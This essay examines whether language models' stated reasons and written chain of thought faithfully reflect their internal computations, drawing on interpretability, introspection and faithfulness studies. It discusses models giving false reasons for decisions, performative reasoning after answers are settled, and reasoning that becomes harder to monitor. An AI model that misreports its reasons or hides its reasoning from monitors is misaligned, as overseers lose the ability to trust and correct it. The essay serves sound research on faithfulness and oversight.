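
A description can be true without mentioning every step. "I added the two numbers" is true of the network, and so is "I worked out the last digit from the last digits". The question is whether "I carried the 1" can also be true at some level of detail.

Causal abstraction makes the test of this description precise. The school method has a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise, and which affects only the tens digit. The description is true only if something in the network behaves like that variable when researchers swap it between sums. The natural candidate is the rough estimate, because it makes the tens digit 9 rather than 8.

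If the tracing is right, the network's estimate represents the size of the whole sum rather than a carry, so the part of the reply about carrying is false at this level of detail too. Suppose researchers replace the estimate in 36 + 59 with the one from 12 + 13, where nothing carries. The school method with a carry of 0 would give 85, but the network would combine an estimate near 25 with a last digit of 5 and give 25. An estimate from 31 + 52, where nothing carries either, would not distinguish the two methods. The network would combine an estimate near 83 with a last digit of 5 and give 85, matching the school method only because 31 + 52 and 36 + 59 both have a 3 and a 5 in the tens column.

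An ordinary description of a model's procedure can also be true. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. It represents these numbers as positions on circles, which no user would guess. But if the model wrote that it had treated August as month 8, added 6 and converted the result back to a month, its account would still be true. Whether a coarse description is true therefore depends on the particular mechanism, and an unfamiliar way of representing numbers does not by itself make the description false.

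### What a false reason shows about identity

The identity thesis is only about *true* reason-explanations, so a false one is not a counterexample. Similarly, mistaking another man for the dean at a party does not show that the dean and the professor of anatomy are two people.

In version B, the ratio did not lead to the refusal, so there is no process from ratio to refusal for any mechanism to be identical with. The explanation to compare with the network is the true one, which cites the user's remark. Hint experiments also depend on there being a true explanation. Young counts an explanation as unfaithful because he can say, in ordinary terms, that the model chose C because a professor supposedly believed C was correct.

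Some hints are easier to describe as reasons than others. A person might sensibly give weight to a professor's opinion. It is harder to see an option's position in a list as a reason. The model may have picked up on a pattern ("the answer has always been the first one"), or it may only have tended to repeat a letter. In the second case, the position caused the choice without being the model's reason for it, like the smell of bread in the bakery.

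A model that cites the ratio when the remark was responsible has given the wrong reason, but the decision can still be explained by a reason. Explanation by reasons could face a far more serious threat if no reason fitted, whoever did the explaining. Suppose researchers could rerun a model's loan decisions as often as they liked, with any edit to the application or the conversation, and still found no considerations that predicted the next verdict. Suppose also that the verdicts followed from an internal quantity that responds to a mixture of number formats, sentence lengths and tone. Then the fault would lie with explaining the verdicts by reasons, not with the model's reports. If that quantity usually rose and fell with the ratio, so that "the debt was too high" had been a fair guide most of the time, it would be a successor to the reason. If explanations by reasons had never predicted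 anything, there would be a case for eliminating them.

The published experiments are far from that. The models Young tested answered between 67.7% and 90.9% of the questions correctly without a hint, and about two thirds of the hints that added text failed to switch the answer. The content of the questions evidently had a large effect on the answers, as one would expect if the models were responding to considerations in the questions.

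The arithmetic case is closer to a mismatch in kind, because the model described a procedure that it apparently does not have. Knowing about the two paths also lets us predict errors that we would not expect from the school method. A person who adds 36 and 59 and forgets the carried 1 gets 85, while a network whose estimate is too far off could get either 85 or 105. But the better description is still in ordinary language. People estimate a total and check the last digit when they look over a restaurant bill, and can easily say so. The finding replaces one everyday account of the procedure with another, and "it added them" is true under both.

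A lender could test how much of this applies to its own model by collecting applications with ratios over the limit that the model approves without the user's remark and declines with it. Suppose it finds 100, and the model cites only the ratio in 60 of them. The lender then cuts the payments in those 60 to 30% of income and leaves the remark in. If the model still declines 45, the stated reason was false in those cases, which are instances of version B. In the 15 it now approves, the stated reason was true but incomplete, because the decline required both the ratio and the remark. None of the 60 counts against the identity thesis. Researchers should look for a path from the remark to the verdict in the 45, and for two causes that work only together in the 15. Finding that the paths had nothing in common, even among cases with the same model and the same true reason, would count against the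 thesis.

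## When the written reasoning is itself part of the computation

A reason that a model writes after its verdict may have had nothing to do with the verdict, but reasoning written beforehand is part of the input from which the model produces its answer. If it writes "The ratio is 52%, which is over the limit" and then declines, that sentence may have helped to cause the refusal. The stated reason would then be a step in the computation as well as a description of it, so this is the most favourable case for the identity thesis.

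### Ten updates in a network of fixed depth

Writing also lets a model do calculations that it could not do otherwise. Suppose a model has to start from 7 and apply one rule ten times: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The values are 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20 and 10. The updates have to be done in order, because whether to halve or triple depends on the previous result. During a single pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, and the number of layers is fixed. If each update took four layers, a network with 24 layers could do only six updates before it had to answer.

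If the model writes each value down, each pass does only one update. After the model writes "22", the next pass starts again from the lowest layer with 22 in the text. The ten updates can then use 40 layers' worth of successive computation, although the network has only 24. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the chain of thought as the only way for a transformer to get information from its later layers back to its earlier ones. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mechanisms of reasoning, describes attention components called "iteration heads", which look back at a written "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

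A network can add ten numbers in four rounds instead of ten successive steps, by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. So writing should help much more with some problems than with others. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Without written steps, its depth limits how many computations it can do in succession. They also trained transformers on four problems. One was a kind of addition, which shallow networks could do without writing. The others, such as squaring a number repeatedly, seem to require many successive steps, though this rests on widely believed but unproven conjectures. On these, networks without written steps either needed to be very deep or failed, while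 networks with written steps needed only a few layers.

Larger models show the same effect. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 nested logical expressions, which were like "(True and False) or (True xor True)" but with 31 operations each. The model got 99.2% right when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer at once. Guessing would give 50%. According to Pan and colleagues, a comparison across 20 benchmarks showed that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic.

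The loan case requires one division and one comparison, which a large model could presumably do in a single pass. If it writes out its reasoning anyway, we can't assume the verdict depended on what it wrote.

### Vehicle and content

A written sentence, like a feature, has a vehicle (here the string of tokens) and a content (what it means to a reader), so the identity claim has two versions. *Identity of vehicle* is the claim that the string of tokens is one of the states the computation passes through. *Identity of content* adds that the string affects later steps because of what it means to a reader. The ten updates support only identity of vehicle, since they show that the model needs to write something down but not that it has to write what a person would.

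Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain the difference by imagining someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, this person can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write down only the last result, or use private abbreviations. Everything on the board could be essential to the solution, and an observer could still misread it. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is an externalised state: it contains what the model needs in order to continue, and need not describe what the model has done. (The software does keep activations from earlier passes, but the network could recompute them all from the text.)

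Their argument implies that the text written for the ten updates need not look much like an explanation. A model that did two updates per pass could write only 11, 17, 26, 40 and 10. A model could also add 10 to every value before writing it and subtract 10 whenever it read one. It would write 32, 21, 44 and so on, ending with 20, and then give the answer 10. A reader would see a series of mistakes, although the model had done every update correctly.

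This proves that text can work as part of a computation without meaning what it seems to mean, but it doesn't show that any model works this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Models learn from text that people wrote, and the best way to predict such text is to use words as people use them. Levy and colleagues accept that training may have this effect. But developers also reward reasoning models for correct answers, whatever the reasoning looks like. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much more training of this kind could make the text harder to understand. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

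Levy and colleagues also say that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation of the computation. That is too strong if they mean it to cover considerations as well as procedures. The written values are a poor account of the procedure because they leave out the rule for getting from one to the next. But "it wrote 34 because the previous value was 11" gives a consideration, and it is true if the model read the 11 and would have written something else after a different number.

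In the loan case, we could separate vehicle from content by editing the model's written reasoning just before it gives its verdict, while leaving the application alone:

| The model wrote "The ratio is 52%". Someone changes it to: | If the meaning matters | If only the exact wording matters | If the sentence makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ratio is 30%" | Approves | Hard to predict | Declines |
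| "Payments take 13/25 of income" | Declines | Hard to predict | Declines |

The results support the view that the written reasoning and the computation have the same content only if the model approves after the first edit and declines after the second. A refusal after the first edit would be ambiguous, because the model might have detected that 30% does not fit the application and recalculated the ratio. The second edit is a small version of a test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend, in which researchers paraphrase a model's reasoning and check whether it still performs as well. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using something in the text other than its ordinary meaning. The drop may also be due only to the unfamiliar style, so researchers can first train the model briefly on paraphrased text.

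### Text without a relevant meaning

In some experiments, the extra tokens have no meaning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes problems that transformers could not learn to solve directly but learned to solve perfectly with a row of filler tokens before the answer. Each filler gives the network another position at which to compute. For example, to find out whether one of 20 applicants owes more than every other, a network could use 400 fillers, one for each ordered pair, and make all the comparisons at once.

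Blank filler tokens would not help with the ten updates. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth with blank tokens can solve only problems solvable in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Blank tokens are all alike, so they cannot carry the value 17 from one pass to the next. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes blank tokens as making computation "wider" and written reasoning as making it deeper. It also cites an earlier experiment in which models did worse when researchers replaced their reasoning with dots.

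Blank tokens can therefore help a model without meaning anything, but only on problems that it can divide into parallel parts. On serial problems, the tokens have to vary with the intermediate results, though they could still express those results in a code like the one that adds 10 to every number.

Two other findings show less than they can seem to. Levy and colleagues cite work in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still gave accurate answers. The text might have served as filler, or it might have carried results in a form that people could not recognise, and we can't tell which from the accuracy of the answers. Pan and colleagues report that models can also reach correct answers when the prompt contains examples of invalid reasoning, as long as the examples have a coherent structure. But a person supplied those examples, and the model may have copied their layout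 and then reasoned validly in its own words.

### Results that exist before the words

If a written result is a step in a computation, the network must first have computed it. Chun and colleagues looked for these results in the activations of the model that evaluated logical expressions. For each of the 31 operations, they measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the activations for expressions where the operation was true from those where it was false. In a middle-to-late layer, the separation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and fell soon afterwards. It rose again, though less, when a later operation required the result.

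They found the same pattern in a task much like the loan case. The model read a short description of an applicant, compared figures such as income and credit score with a list of thresholds, and combined the results into a decision. It got all 256 cases right with a fixed layout for its reasoning, and 83.2% right without one.

This complicates the claim that a reason is identical with a written sentence. When the model writes that an applicant meets the income threshold, its judgment could be the activations just before the words or the words themselves. These are different things, so the judgment cannot be identical with both. It is easier to say that the activations first fill the role of the judgment, and that the text later fills part of that role by keeping the result available. The sentence would then be both a report of something the network had already computed and a cause of what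 it computed next.

The words might also be only a report. The results became less cleanly separated after the model wrote them, but Chun and colleagues could still read them from the activations with an ordinary probe long afterwards. Later steps might therefore use the activations and ignore the text. To test this, researchers have to change a written result without changing the activations that came before it.

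### Changing a written number

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on written solutions to problems that involved either multiplying large numbers or finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers. Without written steps, the model's accuracy began to drop when both factors had three digits, but with them it was nearly perfect.

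The researchers then replaced single numbers in the written steps with random ones. In one problem, the model was working out 8,493 × 7 digit by digit, and they changed a carried 2 to a 4. The model went on to write 59,471, which is what the method gives with the wrong carry, instead of the correct 59,451. The activations that had produced the 2 were unchanged, so the later steps must have used the written 4.

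This is good evidence for identity of content, because altering the token changed the rest of the calculation as it should if "4" means four, rather than just disrupting it. The equivalent test in the ten updates would be to change the fourth value from 17 to 16. If the model uses the number as a reader would, it should continue with 8, 4, 2, 1 and 4, and end at 2 instead of 10.

Zhu and colleagues also tested which parts of the text mattered. When they removed all the ordinary words from the training solutions and left only numbers and symbols, the model did about as well. They also tried replacing the digits of each intermediate number with a single vector that encoded it. Accuracy hardly changed in multiplication but fell by 9% in one of the grid problems. The number had to be available, but the model could store it as digits or as a vector. The same content can therefore take different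 forms, which counts against identifying it with any particular string of tokens.

The model did not always use what it had written. The most common reason an intervention failed was that the model took a shortcut when one of the factors was 1. It tended to copy the other factor and ignore the digits it had just worked out, including the one the researchers had altered. Those digits looked like steps towards the result, and they were correct before the alteration.

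The results also come from a small model that the researchers had trained to use a particular written method. Numbers are easier to test than words, because anyone can calculate exactly what should follow from a changed digit. It would be much harder to say what should follow if someone changed a model's "the applicant seems unreliable" to "the applicant seems careless".

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

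Other models sometimes continue to reason in writing when they already have an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final choice among four options by using a probe on its activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another AI model which answer the text so far indicated.

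The results depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, well before the text indicated a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to guessing and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text improved during the reasoning was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

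On a question about what people had meant by the term "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of over 90% to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The model processes this text as input at every later pass, but the text seems to make no difference to the choice. Being read back in is therefore not enough to make text a step towards an answer.

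It is difficult to tell when an answer is settled, though. In another example, the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option had risen to 90% when the model wrote that Python 3 differs from Python 2, and both the text and the probe then switched to another answer. A confident probe shows what the model would probably say if it stopped there, but further reasoning can still change that answer.

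The researchers therefore also picked out the 215 of 522 exam responses in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Turning points, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, were less than half as common per step in these responses as in the others (0.020 against 0.045). So when DeepSeek-R1 writes that it is reconsidering, this is some evidence that its answer really is uncertain. But the researchers found no consistent order. In some comparisons the activations seemed to change before such remarks appeared, and in others afterwards.

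Even on hard questions, much of the text may be unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on the science questions and used half as many tokens. On the exam questions, stopping at 95% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Du and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in the much smaller Qwen3 models. The models' responses to hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while responses to easier problems often had none.

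### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models do their intermediate reasoning without writing any words. In a method called Coconut, the model takes the vector it would normally turn into a token and feeds it back in as the next input. Another method, CODI, trains a model to compress written reasoning into a few such vectors. These vectors are working memory in the same sense as written text, because they carry results from the last layer back to the first.

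Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether models that use these methods depend on the vectors. Each model had six vectors, and the researchers replaced one at a time with zeros. This changed 10 to 20% of answers or more in several models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but mostly fewer than 10% on common-sense questions. Stronger models were less sensitive. The researchers also traced how changing one step affected later ones. In models that reasoned in words, each step mainly affected the next, as one would expect of an argument. In models that reasoned in vectors, a step often directly affected much later ones.

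These models write no sentence that anyone could identify with a state of the computation. If they still reason about the problems, having an intermediate result cannot be the same kind of thing as writing a sentence. Type identity faced the same difficulty when a model declined a loan in French, but here there is no language at all. Either words or vectors can serve as working memory, so the comparison supports realisation.

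The vectors may still have content. Zhu and colleagues knew what theirs meant because they had designed the code. With Coconut, researchers would have to use interchange interventions to find the content, as they do for activations. Replacing a vector with zeros can show that the model's output depends on something in it, but not what that something is.

There could also be a great deal to interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how many elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, a model can do in succession without producing anything people can read. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers, the upper limit is 4,490 for its longest inputs, though the number of reasoning steps is far smaller. If a model of this size reasoned through 1,000 unreadable vectors in a row, the limit would rise to about 4.5 million operations.

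### Reasons written before and after the verdict

The evidence that the written text is part of the computation (identity of vehicle) is strongest for tasks that need more successive steps than one pass allows, such as long multiplication and deeply nested logic. The model fails at these tasks without intermediate text, and the text has to carry information that blank tokens cannot. The evidence that the computation uses what the text means (identity of content) is narrower and comes mainly from the multiplication and grid problems, where changing a written number changed the later steps in the way its meaning predicts. Science questions on which the text and the activations progress together are promising, but researchers would have to edit the text to show that its meaning matters. Questions that need only recall support neither claim, and a simple loan application is probably closer to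 these.

Even a sentence that passes both tests may leave out a cause, such as a remark from the user that led the model to write it. A sentence written after the verdict cannot pass either test. Suppose a model writes "The ratio is 52%, which is over the limit" in its reasoning, then "Declined", and then the same sentence again for the applicant. Changing 52% to 30% in the first occurrence, before the verdict, might lead the model to approve. Changing the second cannot affect the verdict, although it may affect the model's answer if the applicant asks a further question. So only the first occurrence could have been a cause of the refusal, even though the two are identical. The second may well be true, and the model may even have copied it from the first, but its truth depends on what happened before the model wrote it.

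## Whether models can learn to report their own mechanisms

To explain a refusal it has already made, a model has to report what happened inside it. Models do this unreliably, but perhaps people would too if nobody had taught them how. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars told a story in which people learn to report their own thoughts. The story also suggests what it would take for a model to report its own features and circuits.

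### The story of Jones

Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk about public things such as stones and behaviour, and say what one another's words meant, but had no concept of a thought. One of them, Jones, proposed a theory that people could act intelligently while silent because of inner episodes resembling speech, which he called thoughts. At first people applied the theory to each other. Tom might see Dick look at the sky and fetch a coat, and conclude that Dick was thinking it would rain. Dick could draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence.

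Jones then trained Dick. He applauded when Dick said "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour strongly supported this, and frowned when the behaviour did not. Eventually Dick could say what he was thinking, fairly reliably, without observing his own behaviour. Words that had been used only to theorize about thoughts could now also be used to report them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber and sees an electron where other people see a puff of smoke.

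Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as a conditional: if people with certain resources learned a certain theory and had a certain training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. Researchers can try something similar with language models, using features in place of thoughts. The story matters for successor concepts because of the following argument:

1. A successor concept has to take over every use of the concept it replaces.
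2. People use reason-talk to report their own thinking as well as to explain what others do.
3. So mechanistic concepts can replace talk of a model's reasons only if the model can use them to report on itself.
4. Training can give a theoretical vocabulary this use, as it did in Dick's case.
5. So whether mechanistic concepts can replace talk of a model's reasons depends partly on whether such training works.

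One could reject the second premise for models, because their stated reasons are false so often that there is hardly a reporting role for mechanistic reports to take over. But users ask for these reasons and act on them, so a replacement would have to offer something in their place. The objection does lower the standard, since mechanistic reports would only have to be better than the reasons models give now. Even for people, Sellars thought access to one's own thoughts was privileged but neither invariable nor infallible.

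A report also has to come about in the right way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written, which rules out Dick's early inferences from his own behaviour. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state, not merely put the state into words. A model with strong activity for "love" would fail this last condition if it completed "I am thinking about" with "love" only because that word had become likely. Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated the last condition directly.

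### Stating hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report how heavily they weighed different considerations. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between two flats, while others chose between loans or holidays. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. Each decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted total.

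Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area, and the flats are otherwise equal. Flat A is rated 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area, and flat B is rated 0.4 and 0.1. A scores 72 − 40 = 32 and B scores 32 − 5 = 27, so Macbeth chooses A.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state the weights without making a choice. The stated weights correlated with the ones the models had used at 0.54 and 0.50. For the models without this fine-tuning, the figures were 0.10 and −0.01, so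 common sense about flats and holidays does not explain the result.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, or about 55% of the variation. The training also helped with 100 new decision-makers, for whom the models could rely only on their prior assumptions. There, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

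This is good evidence of accuracy, but not of grounding. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models what to say about them, without any "looking inward". To test this, researchers would have to alter whatever encodes a weight inside the network and see whether the choices and the stated weights change together.

A weight is also not a mechanistic concept. The researchers calculated it from choices, so it is one of the properties that Sellars called "iffy" and placed in the manifest image. A model that reports "I give ceiling height a weight of 80" is still giving a reason, with a number for how much it counts. The experiment suggests that training can improve a model's reports of its reasons, but it does not test whether a model can report in a successor vocabulary.

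### Explaining features and interventions

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. The researchers used interpretability methods to answer questions about a "target" model, then trained "explainer" models to give the same answers. They could check the explainers' answers against the target's network, while Jones could judge Dick's reports only by his behaviour.

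For one task, they inserted a feature of Llama-3.1-8B into an explainer as if it were a word, and asked what kind of text activates it. A correct answer might be "city names". They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which they had not used in training. To score those descriptions, a separate model used each one to predict where in a text the activation pattern would be strong, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with the facts. Both scores in the table are out of 100:

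| Explainer | Features left out of training | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative (better of two set-ups) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
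| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The other two tasks were about causes, with Qwen3-8B as the target. In one, the explainer predicted the result of activation patching, such as replacing an activation in "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" at a given token and group of layers. As the explainer, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time after training, compared with 5.0% before. Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right 54.1% of the time after the same training.

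The last task, like the experiments on unfaithful explanations, used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change. So a model that rarely acknowledges the effect of a hint can learn to, at least when asked about that hint.

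The Paris task comes closest here to a first-person report in mechanistic terms, since a model that answers correctly describes what a particular activation at a particular layer does. But the skill is narrow, because the model answers questions about a replacement that somebody else has specified and does not volunteer which activations mattered. Dick, by contrast, could say what he was thinking without anyone suggesting a thought to him.

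### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by creating the state themselves. Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a pattern that represented "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, injected the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model said it noticed a thought that seemed to concern loudness or shouting. It said this before the injection had affected its words in a way that could have revealed the answer.

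Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength. He stresses that the models still usually fail, and that they may have made up the rest of what they said about the experience. Both models are from 2025, so the rate may not hold for current ones.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report a reason. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer, as though the model had written it. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its claim about what it had meant therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. In the loan case, researchers could insert "Declined" as a model's answer and see whether the model said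 the decision was unintended.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, whose weights are public. They found features that respond to many different injected patterns and suppress a second set of features, which by default lead the model to answer "No". This resembles the circuit that made Claude 3.5 Haiku say it lacked information about Michael Batkin. The model named the injected concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

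The ability does not come from learning to predict text. Before any further training, Gemma3-27B claimed to notice an injection in about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When Macar and colleagues carried out this step, the model claimed to notice an injection 14.4 percentage points more often in trials with one than in trials without. When they trained it on the preferred answers alone, it claimed this 13.5 points less often in trials with an injection than in trials without.

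That looks much like Jones's applause and frowns, but the ability didn't depend on any particular subject in the training data, so it seems to be a by-product. Training can also hide the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts, and when the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%.

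In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in large open models and found that the models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". A loan model with this ability might detect that something unusual had affected its verdict and then name the ratio, because that is what usually affects such verdicts. Its explanation would be no better than the guesses Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made about why they chose their stockings.

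### Decoders from activations to words

Researchers can also translate activations into words without asking the model for a report. The simplest decoders apply the network's last step to an activation from an earlier layer. Others insert the activation into a model's input and ask the model to describe it. The untrained Llama in the table worked this way and did poorly on features. Researchers have also trained models to answer questions about other models' activations.

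Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a decoder called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. A global workspace is an idea from psychology, a shared store whose contents are available to many separate processes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain how the lens works. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change to the activation at one token would change the final layer at that token and later ones. They average these effects over ordinary text to get a matrix J, and use it to convert the activation before applying the network's last step:

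word probabilities = softmax(W × normalise(J × activation))

W gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), where the first counts towards the word "income" and the second towards "debt". If we read the activation directly and leave out the normalisation, "income" gets a probability of 73%. But if the later layers usually halve the first number and triple the second, the converted activation is (1, 3), and "debt" gets 88%.

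The lens therefore estimates what an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. If the contents the lens picks out form a workspace, the model could use the same state to reach its verdict, explain it and answer a further question, which is much of what a belief about the debt should do. But a disposition to say "debt" is not yet a thought about debt, let alone a reason, because the word could come from "the debt is too high" or "the debt is fine". Chalmers raised this difficulty for lists of active concepts. The lens would also miss a state that influenced the verdict without making any relevant word more likely.

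Wang and colleagues tested whether comparing such readings with written reasoning could detect unfaithful explanations. They found words whose lens directions distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning, then trained a simple classifier on how strongly activations matched those directions across layers and stages of the text. Across five datasets, the classifier's average balanced accuracy was 0.749 with one model's activations and 0.737 with another's, where guessing would give 0.5. The best other methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, and AI judges that read only the text averaged about 0.58 and 0.50.

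However, Wang and colleagues read the activations of two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, as they processed reasoning that mostly came from other, larger models. These activations show how one model processes a text, which may differ a great deal from how another model produced it. The words that helped the classifier most on one dataset were general ones such as "text", "provided" and "assess", so it could flag an explanation without revealing the true reason.

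The comparison with the judges is also weaker than it seems. In the same dataset, BonaFide, every answer followed a misleading hint, and an explanation counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint. A careful reader could usually tell from the text whether it did. The judges were small models that scored 0.581 and 0.425, which suggests that they missed information the text contained.

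### Privileged access

Li and colleagues' privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Sceptics reply that models may appear to introspect only because they are good at learning correlations, which an outsider could learn too. Song and colleagues (2025) therefore count a model as introspecting only if it knows itself better than an outside observer with equal means could.

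The table gives the hypothesis some support. Qwen3-8B had the same training as Llama-3.1-8B but did worse at describing Llama's features, and far worse at describing its whole activations. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse too. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did about as well as the target, Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues found that the more similar an explainer's activations were to the target's, the better it tended to do. For the two tasks about causes, they compared Qwen3-8B only with Llama, so a close relative of Qwen might have done just as well.

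Whether a model has an advantage over an outsider in reporting its own mechanisms also depends on what the outsider has access to, so it might have an advantage over its users but not over its developers. In the hint task, an outsider who could run Qwen3-8B with and without the hint would get every answer right. When Lindsey injects a concept, someone who sees only the conversation cannot tell, but someone who can read the activations could look for the concept directly.

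Plunkett and colleagues did not test for privilege in this sense. Their outsider was the original model, which had never seen the choices. An observer who had seen enough choices could calculate the weights, as the researchers did. They cite an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues in which each model learned to predict its own answers better than other models could. As they point out, a model could do this by working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing how it reached that answer.

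For Sellars, by contrast, Dick's access to his own thoughts is privileged because he can report them without inferring them from his behaviour, whereas Tom has to infer them. The story doesn't require Dick to be right more often than Tom, and Jones relied on evidence available to everyone when he decided whether to applaud Dick's reports. So a model that reported its states directly, but less accurately than a good probe, could have privileged access in Sellars's sense and still fail Song and colleagues' test.

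The argument about successor concepts needs Sellars's sense, because the new vocabulary has to take over the old one's use in direct reports. Song and colleagues' standard matters more to someone deciding whether to ask the model or examine it. An applicant has only the model's report and needs it to be accurate, whether or not a developer could get a more accurate answer by examining the model.

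### Self-knowledge or a second instrument

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned copy of a model explains the original. They accept that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The copy resembles a separate instrument built almost the same way as the thing it measures. Llama-3-8B's success in explaining Llama-3.1-8B supports this description, since explaining a different model is not introspection.

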